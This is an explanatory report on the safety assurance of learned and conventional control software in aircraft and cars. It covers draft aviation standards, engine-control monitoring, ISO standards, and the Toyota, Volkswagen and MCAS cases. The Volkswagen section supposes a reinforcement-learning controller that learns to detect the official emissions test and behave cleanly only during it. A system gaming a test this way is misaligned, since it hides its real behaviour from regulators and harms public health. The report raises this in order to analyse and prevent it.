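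**Verification.** Under the 3/n rule, a team needs 3,000 independent images without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. A camera taking 30 images a second on an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second collects that many in fewer than four approaches. But those images are nearly identical, so testing on them would show almost nothing about performance in rain or a low sun. The team would have to count approaches instead, and would need about 3,000 of them, spread across the domain's conditions in the proportions that pilots will meet.

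**Implementation.** The engineers write a description of the trained model, and programmers use it to build the version for the aircraft. The onboard computer may store numbers less precisely than the computers used for training, which can slightly shift the predicted corners. If the largest error in the test set rises from 4.5 pixels to 5.5, a network that met its requirement no longer does. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that checking each piece of software and hardware separately cannot rule this out, so the team has to run the tests again on the integrated system.

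### A moving publication date

The 2024 paper on surveillance missions gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a first public version of the standard. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. By August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming for June 2026. In June 2026, the slides in ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), from a workshop on open-source software in safety systems, gave the end of 2026 as the date. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a meeting on 7 December.

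Even if the committee meets that date, the first users will have little guidance, because EUROCAE does not plan to publish the supporting information and worked use cases until June 2027. It plans to publish them along with a report on what reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) would require. The drafters intend a second issue of the standard to cover it and other techniques.

In the meantime, regulators can approve products by agreeing the terms case by case. The UK regulator, the CAA, did this in *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* because its specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover machine learning. Dubois expected the first applications in Europe to be systems that warn of runway overruns, followed by systems that detect other traffic (*EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*).

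### Europe's levels of AI

A DAL depends on how much harm a failure could do. EASA adds a separate scale for how much the software decides, and EASA (2026) describes its four levels in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. The runway detector could be at any of these levels.

| AI level | Role of the software | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorts recordings of past landings |
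| 1 | Assists a person | Shows the pilot the distance from the centreline |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Steers while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human involvement at the time | Lands the aircraft by itself |

SMART, which only makes recommendations, would probably be Level 1. A low AI level does not necessarily mean a low DAL, because a display that pilots trust can cause an accident even if it does not control the aircraft. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and wants the human's role to be workable in normal and abnormal conditions.

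On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, which adapt the requirements of the EU AI Act to aviation. The rules would require developers to define an operational domain, show that their data represent it, and monitor the system in service. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the proposal initially limits how critical the systems can be and prohibits them from learning in operation. Developers could still retrain a model on the ground and release it as a controlled change.

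The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, which are systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation, and was due in 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

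EASA's guidance has gone further than its rules. The agency sets out its expectations in concept papers before it writes binding requirements. The latest, which EASA (2026) released for comment on 3 June, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (software that reasons from stored facts and rules) and Level 3, which covers systems that no human watches. The industry standard still stops at supervised learning and DAL C. The guidance does not commit EASA to approving such systems soon, and Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 before 2035, and none before 2050 for systems that humans cannot override.

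Some of EASA's expectations are hard to meet. The agency's earlier concept papers ask developers for a generalisation bound, a quantified limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data it learned from. For large networks, the classical mathematical bounds are often so loose that they allow an error rate above 100%. Any model would satisfy such a bound, so it is useless to an assessor. EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting its objectives, including this one.

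### The FAA's roadmap and a first network

The FAA has written less guidance and learned more from individual applications. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out seven principles. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, these principles include working within existing safety processes where possible, starting with low-risk uses, and approving models that have finished learning before approving models that keep learning. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must remain with the people who design it.

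Collins Aerospace provided an early test when it replaced a slow conventional calculation with a small neural network in a function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The function is DAL D, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, the conditions for its use, the training data and the test results. The two then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper.

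This shows that a regulator and a company can agree on evidence for a frozen network without a finished standard. It is weak evidence about harder cases, because a poor altitude recommendation mostly wastes fuel. Collins could also compare the network's answers with those of the calculation it replaced, whereas the runway detector has no such calculation to check against.

### Process and performance

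The FAA's main concern about the draft is that it concentrates on how developers build a model and too little on the model they end up installing. A team could document its data, follow every step and still produce a network that performs badly in low sun. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six properties that the FAA wants developers to specify and demonstrate for the deployed system:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
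- how it behaves inside and outside its operational domain
- its expected error on new inputs
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

For the runway detector, the fifth would mean measuring how far its predicted runway corners move when the picture gets slightly darker. This could reveal a weakness that would not appear in any record of the training process.

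SAE International and EUROCAE reply that the draft is based on performance, because developers set performance requirements at system level and the model has to meet them. They also regard a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. The first point is fair, since most of the work in the runway example was setting a limit of 5 pixels and testing against it. The second is less convincing, because "correct" here means wrong in no more than one image in 1,000, and the developers can only estimate that rate from a sample.

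DO-178C does not prove a failure rate either, so it would be unfair to reject the draft for that alone. But reviewers of ordinary software can read the code and find an "or" that should have been an "and", while reviewers of a network have to look for faults less directly, by inspecting the data and test results. The older process has also been in use for decades, and the new one has almost no service record. The measurements on the FAA's list would provide more direct evidence, but they would still depend on test data and be valid only if the tests resemble real flights.

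The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or trace how they reach their decisions. Taken literally, this stronger demand would exclude most neural networks at any level. EASA asks instead for explanations suited to the person who needs them, so an engineer investigating a fault would get more detail than a pilot on approach.

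### The excluded uses

The limit at DAL C also rules out some of the most valuable uses. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report, says machine learning shows great potential in autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. A wrong instruction from a collision-avoidance system is normally graded hazardous, which means DAL B, so a network like those for ACAS Xu would be outside the standard. The runway detector would be outside it too if it guided an automatic landing in fog, where a mistake could destroy the aircraft. The draft does cover the detector when it works in daylight alongside instruments that already give the same information, but that is when pilots need its help least.

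The drafters, SAE International and EUROCAE, say the limits are deliberate. They describe their approach as incremental and cautious, and say the cap on assurance levels guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. EASA intends to revisit its own restrictions as assurance methods improve. Beginning with modest uses makes sense because an unexpected weakness in a DAL C system should cause a few difficult minutes rather than a crash.

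Experience at DAL C can justify only part of the next step. Suppose 1,000 aircraft carry the same frozen network, each flies 3,000 hours a year, and the network never fails dangerously. By the 3/n rule, the fleet's record would support the failure rate required for level C after about five weeks, for level B after ten years, and for level A after 1,000 years. Each retraining would restart the count unless the developers could show that the old evidence still applied. Years of clear-weather approaches would also provide little evidence of how the network performs in fog.

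Reaching level A will therefore depend on better design evidence as well as service experience. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* proposes stored corrections for ACAS Xu that come from the original table, but nobody has such a table for every possible photograph of a runway. A monitor could reject the detector's answers when they disagree with satellite navigation, but the aircraft would then be relying on satellite navigation in the cases where the camera was supposed to provide an independent check.

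EASA is also considering whether to give credit for accidents that a system prevents. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog summary of the June concept paper, describes a proposal to lower the required assurance by one level if a system makes flying safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. A function at level B could then qualify for level C, and the draft standard could cover it if the committee accepted the reduced level. But the developer would have to demonstrate the benefit before the system had much of a service record.

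## Learned components in engine control units

An engine control unit is the computer that sets the air, fuel and spark for every combustion in a car's engine. A four-cylinder engine at 3,000 revolutions per minute burns fuel 100 times a second, too fast for a driver to review the unit's decisions. Aviation engineers are still working out a standard for learned components, but some cars have had them in their engine control units for about twenty years. These components mostly detect faults or estimate quantities, and the rest of the unit follows formulas and tables that engineers prepared.

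### From the pedal to the spark

Bosch (2020), a major supplier, lists fuel supply, air, injection and ignition among the things its engine control unit manages. The unit measures accelerator pedal position, crankshaft speed, incoming airflow, coolant temperature and the oxygen left in the exhaust. In most modern cars, no cable connects the pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. The unit treats the pedal position as a request for torque, the turning force at the crankshaft.

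Suppose a driver presses the pedal halfway at 2,100 rpm in a car with a two-litre turbocharged engine. COBB Tuning's *Volkswagen MK7 / MK7.5 GTI / Golf R, A7 GLI, 8V A3* lists values that the firm's equipment can read from several Volkswagen and Audi models. They include the driver's requested torque, which comes from tables of maximum torque, and a scaling factor from "driver interpretation maps". For a half-pressed pedal, such a map might hold 0.65 at 2,000 rpm and 0.60 at 2,500 rpm. The control unit interpolates between these entries and gets 0.64. If the maximum torque at that speed is 250 newton metres (Nm), the driver has requested 160 Nm.

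Another table might show that 160 Nm needs 500 milligrams of air in each cylinder, so the unit opens the throttle until that much flows in. A further table gives the spark timing, perhaps 15 degrees of crankshaft rotation before the piston reaches the top. A late spark wastes fuel, while one that is too early can cause knock, in which part of the mixture explodes by itself and hammers the piston. Engineers find the values for these tables by running engines on test benches, a process called calibration.

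The fuel follows from the air. Petrol burns completely, with no oxygen left over, at about 14.7 parts of air to one of fuel by mass:

500 mg ÷ 14.7 = 34.0 mg of fuel

If the unit underestimates the air by 10%, at 450 mg, it injects 450 ÷ 14.7 = 30.6 mg of fuel, which is 10% too little for the 500 mg of air actually in the cylinder. The true ratio is 500 ÷ 30.6 = 16.3, a lean mixture. The engine loses some power and burns the mixture more slowly and less evenly. A cold engine may hesitate or misfire.

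The effect on emissions is larger. Auckenthaler, Onder and Geering explain in *Control-Oriented Investigation of Switch-Type Air/Fuel Ratio Sensors* that the law limits nitrogen oxides, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and that petrol cars rely on a three-way catalyst to remove them. The catalyst strips the oxygen from nitrogen oxides, which works poorly when the exhaust already contains spare oxygen. A 10% lean mixture therefore lets most of the nitrogen oxides through.

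A sensor in the exhaust normally detects the spare oxygen, and the unit adds fuel until the mixture is right again. The unit also stores the correction for next time. This lets the system tolerate errors in the air estimate, but a poor estimate can go unnoticed for months. Sensor feedback is also unavailable in the first seconds after a cold start, before the sensor has warmed up.

### Learned components in production cars

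Misfire detection was one of the first uses of learned components in engine control. When a cylinder misfires, unburnt fuel burns in the catalyst and can overheat it. Automotive IQ's *Sensors for Onboard Diagnostics and Emissions Monitoring* lists misfire among the faults that a car's diagnostics should monitor. A misfire usually shows up as a slight slowing of the crankshaft. In a twelve-cylinder engine at 6,000 rpm, though, a combustion is due every 1.7 milliseconds, and the long crankshaft twists and springs back enough to mask the change. Ford's researchers trained neural networks to recognise the pattern of a misfire, and the Aston Martin DB9, which went on sale in 2004, used one.

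Even a very accurate detector needs hand-written logic around it. At 600 combustions a second, a network that wrongly reported a misfire once in 100,000 combustions would raise a false alarm about every three minutes. Diagnostic software therefore counts misfires over hundreds of revolutions before it turns on the warning lamp.

Software can also estimate a quantity instead of measuring it, which saves the cost of a sensor. COBB Tuning's list includes a modelled exhaust temperature upstream of the turbocharger. Such a model can be a physical formula, a table or a trained network, and the list does not specify which. Bosch's *Electronic engine control unit* (2025) is similarly vague about learning. It advertises "model based and self learning functions", which could mean a trained model or the kind of stored fuel correction that cars have had for decades.

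Bosch has also built a circuit into some of its engine controllers that evaluates Gaussian process models quickly. A Gaussian process predicts a value from nearby measurements and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Suppose engineers want to predict the point in the crankshaft's rotation by which half of the fuel's heat has been released. Before measuring anything, they expect it to be 10 degrees after the piston reaches the top of its stroke, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. They then measure 6 degrees at 2,000 rpm. They assume that results at similar speeds are similar, with a correlation r = e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance from 2,000 rpm in units of 500 rpm. If the measurement has no noise, the prediction is 10 − 4r degrees, with a standard deviation of 4√(1 − r²) degrees.

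| Engine speed | Correlation r | Prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 rpm | 0.98 | 6.1° | 0.8° |
| 2,500 rpm | 0.61 | 7.6° | 3.2° |
| 3,500 rpm | 0.01 | 10.0° | 4.0° |

Far from the data, the model's prediction returns to the engineers' first guess and its uncertainty returns to 4 degrees. An ordinary neural network would output a prediction at 3,500 rpm without this warning. But the uncertainty accounts only for the inputs the model has, so without an input for carbon deposits, it will stay small at 2,100 rpm however dirty the engine becomes.

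### Experiments on test engines

Research goes considerably further than production. Some of it uses learning in the laboratory and puts only the result in the vehicle. *Data-driven Control with Real-time Uncertainty Compensation for Multi-Fuel Engines* (2026) concerns an engine that must run on fuels that differ in how readily they ignite. The researchers fit a Gaussian process to data they collect, to predict combustion timing from the fuel, the engine speed and two control settings, one of which is the timing of the main injection. They then invert the model to find the settings that should produce each desired combustion timing for a given fuel and speed, and store those settings in a table. This is the reverse of the ACAS Xu work, because a learned model becomes a table that a conventional controller can read. An engineer can inspect every entry, but the entries are only as accurate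 as the model.

*Automated and Risk-Aware Engine Control Calibration Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses Gaussian processes to automate calibration. The model predicts cylinder pressure and how much it varies between combustion cycles, so the search for better settings can avoid those with a high risk of breaking a limit. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers treat several components of the pressure curve as independent, and acknowledge that this might make the predicted variation less accurate. If so, a risk limit that depends on that variation would also be less accurate.

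Reinforcement learning, which relies on a numerical reward, is harder to use because a bad trial can destroy the engine. Researchers therefore often start in simulation. *Transfer of Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers from Model- to Hardware-in-the-Loop* (2023) describes moving controllers for exhaust gas recirculation from a pure simulation to a bench where real control hardware controlled a simulated engine. Starting with a controller trained in simulation made training on the bench about six times faster, but the researchers had to adjust the reward for the real hardware.

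Julian Bedei and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University then moved to a real engine and published the results in January 2025. Their single-cylinder research engine ignited its fuel by compression rather than with a spark. This is efficient and clean, but hot gas left over from one combustion affects the next, so errors can build up. A single unsuitable command could raise the pressure fast enough to damage the engine, or make it misfire and stop. Nobody knew the safe limits in advance, so the team had to find them by experiment.

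The learning software had to follow a changing target for the engine's load. Before each command took effect, a safety monitor compared the situation with the most similar ones on record and used them to judge whether the command was safe. With this protection, the software learned on the engine itself. Its typical error was about 0.14 bar of mean cylinder pressure, or roughly 5% at a load of 3 bar, which is comparable with that of earlier neural network controllers. The team then changed the reward to favour ethanol, and the software adapted its settings to burn a larger share of it.

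The experiment shows that reinforcement learning on a real engine is feasible with a monitor in place. It does not show how the controller would perform on a worn engine, on a cold morning or with several cylinders at once. The monitor also depended on data, so it would have had little basis for comparison in unfamiliar conditions, where the controller is also most likely to make a mistake.

A monitor can instead be based on physics. *Optimal control barrier functions for RL based safe powertrain control* (Hailemichael, Ayalew and Ivanco, 2024) proposes a filter that replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. It uses a function that measures the margin to a limit. A simple version might let the controller use up at most a fifth of the remaining margin in one step. If the limit is 6,000 rpm and the engine is at 5,500, the margin is 500 and the next speed may be at most 5,600. If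 the learned controller proposes a throttle opening that would take the engine to 5,700, the filter reduces it to the opening for 5,600. The controller can otherwise optimise freely, and the engine stays within the limit provided that the filter predicts the next speed correctly.

### Three levels of monitoring

Production cars have a more established safeguard called E-Gas, short for "electronic gas pedal". A working group of German carmakers developed this monitoring concept when electronics replaced the throttle cable, before machine learning was widely used in cars. Texas Instruments, a chip maker, describes it as a well-trusted architecture that engineers can also use outside engine management. E-Gas has three levels, which dSPACE, a maker of development equipment, also builds into one of its test controllers.

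The first level controls the engine. It contains the tables and calculations described above, along with basic checks on sensors and wiring. Any learned component that sets air, fuel or spark belongs at this level.

**Torque monitoring.** The second level uses simpler software to recalculate how much torque the driver's pedal position permits, and compares this with the torque the engine is producing. Suppose the driver's foot is off the pedal and the permitted torque is 30 Nm, including a tolerance. If the engine is producing 90 Nm, the monitor cuts the fuel or closes the throttle.

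Both calculations normally run on the same processor, which could be faulty. A separate chip therefore sends the processor a series of test inputs. If the responses are wrong or late, the chip can shut off the throttle motor or injectors independently of the processor.

*EGAS Architecture Concept*, by an engineer who writes as nvdungx, sets out the rules behind the design. The monitor must be simple and depend as little as possible on how the driver reacts. The system must test its ability to shut off the engine in every driving cycle, because a failed shut-off switch would otherwise go unnoticed until it was needed. The system should react in stages and stop the engine only if no milder response is controllable.

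This arrangement suits learned components well because the torque monitor checks only the result. Its weakness is that it enforces only an upper limit on torque.

| Error in the learned component | Consequence | Does the torque monitor catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle opens with no foot on the pedal | The car surges forward | Yes, if its inputs are correct |
| Too little torque | The car loses power while overtaking | No, the torque is below the limit |
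| Spark slightly too early | Knock damages the pistons over months | No |
| Exhaust temperature estimate too low | The turbocharger or catalyst overheats | No |
| Mixture 10% lean | Nitrogen oxides rise | No |
| Missed misfires | The catalyst overheats and emissions rise | No |

Other mechanisms catch some of these errors. The control unit can delay the spark when a knock sensor detects knock, and it can use the oxygen sensor's readings to correct the mixture. These checks are little help if a learned estimate has replaced the sensor they rely on, which is one reason to be careful about removing physical sensors to save money.

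The torque monitor can also miss a surge if it shares an input with the controller. Suppose a learned estimate of the air is 10% too low, and both the controller and the monitor use it. The oxygen sensor corrects the fuel, so the engine produces its full 110 Nm, but the monitor calculates only 99 Nm from the air estimate. If the permitted torque is 105 Nm, the monitor does not detect the excess. An excess of 5 Nm is harmless, but the same mechanism would hide a larger one if the estimate were even lower. This is a common-cause failure like the one in the UK flight-plan system. The remedy is to give the monitor its own measurement of the air, or at least a hand-written estimate that does not use the learned one.

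### How ISO 26262 grades hazards

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, is the car industry's main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. It uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest. Aptiv's *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?* explains that the carmaker usually does the first step, listing a function's hazards and judging the risk of each.

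Engineers grade each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, from E1 (very rarely) to E4 (more than 10% of driving time). Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could. The standard sets out the resulting levels in a table, but adding the three numbers always gives the same result. A total of 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

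The grades below are illustrative, and a real analysis would consider many more situations.

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong surge in slow traffic near pedestrians | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | C |
| Loss of power while overtaking on a country road | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | A |
| Stall at traffic lights | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | Quality management |

Aviation's levels depend mainly on how bad the outcome is. Car grades also account for controllability, which makes sense because drivers have brakes, but this makes the grade depend partly on assumptions about how people behave. A single function can also need several grades. In a thesis on electromechanical brakes, Schrade concludes that the system must guarantee gentle braking at ASIL D, while hard braking can generally have a lower level.

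For level D, the standard sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per hundred million hours. It sets no such target for software, but its rules for software design, review and testing are stricter at higher levels. Under certain conditions, engineers can give the full integrity level to a monitor and a lower one to the controller it supervises. This could allow a learned component into an engine controller without anyone having to prove much about it, but the monitor and the controller must be independent. Nvdungx considers the E-Gas arrangement suitable up to ASIL B and prefers two complete processing channels for C and D.

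The standard's scales measure injuries to people, so early piston wear and excess nitrogen oxide emissions do not appear in the hazard table. Yet pollution from millions of cars harms many people's health.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 26262 was written to address faults, such as a broken wire or a line of code that departs from its specification. A neural network can produce a dangerous output without either kind of fault. For example, a network that estimates the engine's air intake may perform badly at high altitude because its training data contained few mountain roads, even if every chip and line of code is working as designed.

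ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), numbered ISO/PAS 8800, addresses this gap. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard, and it applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. Like ISO 26262, it covers random hardware errors and systematic errors, but it also covers what ISO calls "output insufficiencies", which would include the estimator's poor results in the mountains.

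A developer would use ISO/PAS 8800 to build a safety case that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. A draft contents list includes safety requirements, metrics and thresholds, architectural measures, and data. For the air estimator, the requirement might be an error below 5% across the stated range of altitudes and temperatures. The evidence would include the number of measurements from each part of that range, and an architectural measure might be a second estimate from the throttle position and engine speed. This approach resembles the draft aviation standard, but ISO/PAS 8800 has already been published and sets no upper limit on integrity level.

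The specification leaves much of the detail to developers. According to ISO, it covers machine learning in general, does not detail methods such as deep neural networks, and gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. The lack of guidelines for tools matters for engines because if a Gaussian process fills in a calibration table in the laboratory and only the table goes into the car, the learned model is arguably a tool, yet its errors still end up in the engine. The specification may soon change, since ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

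### Toyota's throttle software

Toyota's unintended acceleration cases show how hard it is to determine whether engine software caused an accident, even when the software contains no machine learning and experts can read every line. Between 2000 and 2010, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, received 426,911 complaints about all makes of car. Experts classed 9,698 of them as unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those involved Toyota vehicles. Sticking pedals and floor mats that trapped the pedal explained some cases. NHTSA asked NASA whether the electronic throttle could explain others.

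NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) focused on the 2005 Camry. The team examined more than 280,000 lines of code, tested six cars whose owners had complained, and exposed them to strong electromagnetic interference. None of the tests produced the large throttle openings that drivers had reported. The car had several safeguards, including a fuel cut that limited the engine to 2,500 rpm if either pedal sensor indicated the driver had released the pedal.

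NASA found two ways the system could in theory open the throttle without recording a fault. One required two electrical faults in the pedal sensors, with exactly the right resistance and timing to imitate a real press. In one car's pedal, a tin whisker (a hair-like crystal that can grow from tin plating) had already caused the first of the two faults. But warranty records did not show the pattern of fault codes that NASA would expect if such faults were common. The other way required a software malfunction that the monitoring chip failed to detect, and NASA found no path in the code that would cause one.

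The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that the agencies had found no electronic cause of dangerous unintended acceleration. NASA wrote more cautiously that the absence of proof "does not mean it could not occur".

Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs in an Oklahoma lawsuit, reached a different conclusion after his team studied the code for about 18 months. The case concerned a 2007 crash that injured the driver of a 2005 Camry and killed her passenger. In his slides for the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr argues that NASA received incorrect information about important safeguards.

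| Point | NASA's information in 2011 | Barr's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction in the main processor's memory | Present | Absent |
| Spare copies of critical variables | Stored | Missing for several, including the target throttle angle |
| Use of the stack, a working area of memory | 41%, according to Toyota | 94% |
| Code of the monitoring chip | Not supplied | Reviewed, with gaps in its checks |

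A program that overfills the stack can overwrite neighbouring data, which in this car included the operating system's record of which tasks to run. The software had 24 tasks, and a change to a single bit could stop one of them. Barr concentrated on one he called Task X, which converted the pedal position into a throttle command and also contained all five fail-safe modes that NASA had described. If Task X stopped, the throttle could stay open while the safeguards that should have closed it stopped too.

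Two other safeguards remained. A watchdog timer was supposed to restart the processor if the software stopped working, but when engineers stopped one task at a time, it missed 15 of the 24 in at least one test. The monitoring chip checked whether the main processor had detected a change in the brake pedal and cut the throttle if it hadn't, but this worked only when the driver pressed or released the brake. In one test, the driver was already touching the brake when Task X stopped, and no safeguard acted for more than 30 seconds. To end the acceleration, the driver would have had to lift their foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in an emergency.

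This design is poor by the E-Gas rules because the safeguard depends on the driver's reaction. Barr proposed restarting the processor whenever the driver brakes and the throttle fails to close. He estimated that this would have cost nothing per car because the chip already had the inputs and the spare capacity.

In October 2013, the jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a safety advocacy firm, reported that Toyota settled before the jury could decide on further damages. Koopman (2014), who testified for the plaintiffs, points to 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that the driver was braking against an open throttle.

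### NHTSA's answer to Barr

The owner of a 2010 Corolla cited Barr's work in a petition asking NHTSA for a new investigation. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015) notes that this Corolla had different software from another supplier, but still assesses the theory. Barr had not identified the defect that stopped Task X in the Oklahoma crash, and nobody had seen the task stop by itself on the road. When engineers stopped it deliberately, the throttle did not suddenly open wider and the brakes still worked.

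NHTSA also argued that if Task X stopped while the driver was braking, the throttle would stay at idle. Barr's tests showed that the car could keep gaining speed with the brake lightly applied. The disagreement is partly about which situations are realistic. Someone parking has usually let the engine return to idle before braking, whereas a car on cruise control may still have its throttle open when the driver first touches the brake.

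NHTSA has the better evidence on the typical complaint. Most reports say the car leapt forward in a car park as the driver pressed the brake, and that the brakes could not hold it. Pressing the wrong pedal explains both the timing and the reported brake failure, whereas a stopped task explains neither. In tests, the petitioner's brakes held the car at full throttle with less than 20 pounds of force on the pedal. Of the 163 similar complaints the petitioner submitted, NHTSA attributed 105 to the wrong pedal or late braking, and crash recorder data supported that explanation in 17 of them. An earlier National Academies review found that NHTSA was justified in closing its investigations.

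NHTSA's case against Barr on rare faults is weaker. It objected that his theory was untestable because he had described the number of possible tests as effectively infinite. With 24 tasks that can each be running or stopped, there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations before considering what the car is doing. It is fair to reject an untestable explanation for a particular crash, but the number of combinations also limits what tests that find no fault can show.

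NASA put the rate of reported unintended acceleration at about one event per 1.4 billion miles, or one per 40 million hours at an average of 35 miles per hour. If electronics caused a tenth of these events, they would cause one per 400 million hours, and the 2,000 miles that NHTSA drove in the petitioner's Corolla would have had almost no chance of revealing one. The test was more informative than that rate implies only because the owner had reported several surges in the same car.

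The evidence therefore supports two conclusions that the opposing sides tended to treat as incompatible. Driver error probably caused most of the low-speed crashes, and the Camry's software had single points of failure that a safety-critical system shouldn't have. It is uncertain whether one of these flaws caused the Oklahoma crash, partly because the car kept no record of what its software was doing beforehand and, as Barr noted, restarting the engine erased the evidence.

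A learned component would make such a dispute harder to settle. Barr could point to a particular variable that had no spare copy, but investigators could not single out one of a network's weights in the same way. They would have to replay the inputs through the same version of the network, so the car would need to store the inputs and the version number, especially if the maker sends updates to cars. The same lesson about architecture applies, because if the component that chooses the throttle opening also supplies the safeguards' inputs, they will fail together.

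### Volkswagen and the known test

Volkswagen's diesel engines raise the opposite problem, because their software, which contained no machine learning, did what its makers intended. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that about 482,000 diesel cars had a defeat device, software that made the emission controls less effective outside official tests. The software detected the tests from inputs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure.

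The software could easily recognise the test because its conditions were public and always the same. The car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds, covering about 11 miles in roughly half an hour. The wheels turn but the steering wheel hardly moves. During the test, the emission controls worked fully. On the road, the software switched to different settings, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

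Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit of 0.07 grams per mile by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times. A car driven 12,000 miles a year would emit 0.84 kilograms at the limit and nearly 17 kilograms at 20 times the limit.

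Repeating the laboratory test would not have helped, because the software could distinguish the test from road driving. By the 3/n rule, 300 clean tests would show that a car fails the test less than 1% of the time, but not how it behaves on the road.

With a learned controller, the same behaviour could arise without anyone planning it. Engineers might use reinforcement learning to reward low fuel consumption at all times, but penalise nitrogen oxides only during the official test because they have measurements only there. Many settings that save fuel in a diesel engine also produce more nitrogen oxides. If the controller's inputs distinguish the test from normal driving, the highest reward comes from limiting nitrogen oxides during the test and saving fuel the rest of the time. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this behaviour explicitly, but an inspector searching the learned network's code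 would find no line that produces it.

Distribution shift can cause a milder version of this problem, even in a network trained without a reward. A network trained mostly on data from the test may set the mixture poorly on a steep hill in winter. E-Gas would not detect either problem because the torque would be normal, and a hazard analysis that considers only injuries would also miss both.

Engineers can make both problems less likely by withholding inputs that an engine doesn't need, such as the steering angle, and by measuring emissions on varied roads during training. Regulators can similarly vary the conditions of their tests. Since 2017, the European Union has required new car models to pass a test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. The road test still has published limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, so a controller could be tuned to those limits too. Inspectors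 can reduce that risk by choosing some of the routes and conditions themselves, and by testing cars that customers already own.

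## Changing control software that is already in service

Makers keep changing control software after assessing its safety, to fix faults, add functions or improve handling. A change can break an assumption behind the earlier assessment without anyone noticing. The three changes described here contributed to two airliner crashes, injuries on a third aircraft, and sudden power losses in cars. None of this software used machine learning. Most of the lesson also applies to learned components, but retraining them adds another difficulty.

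### More authority for MCAS on the 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a function in the flight control computers of Boeing's 737 MAX. If the wing meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle, MCAS turns the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Two sensors, one on each side of the nose, measure this angle, called the angle of attack, but MCAS originally used only one of them at a time.

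According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and conditions that airliners rarely meet. It acted only if both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing redesigned it because test pilots had found the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. MCAS could now act at those speeds and move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees. The New York Times reported in 2019 that engineers also dropped the G-force condition, so one faulty sensor could now trigger MCAS.

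This change came before the aircraft entered service, but after Boeing had begun the safety assessment. An international review team found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed function. Boeing relied on pilots to counteract a false activation. Its engineers had recorded a typical reaction time of about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test one of its pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

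Some of the people involved misunderstood the design. In June 2016, a Boeing employee asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The same month, an engineer wrote that a pilot fighting repeated activations could end up with the stabiliser far out of position, but did not consider this a safety issue.

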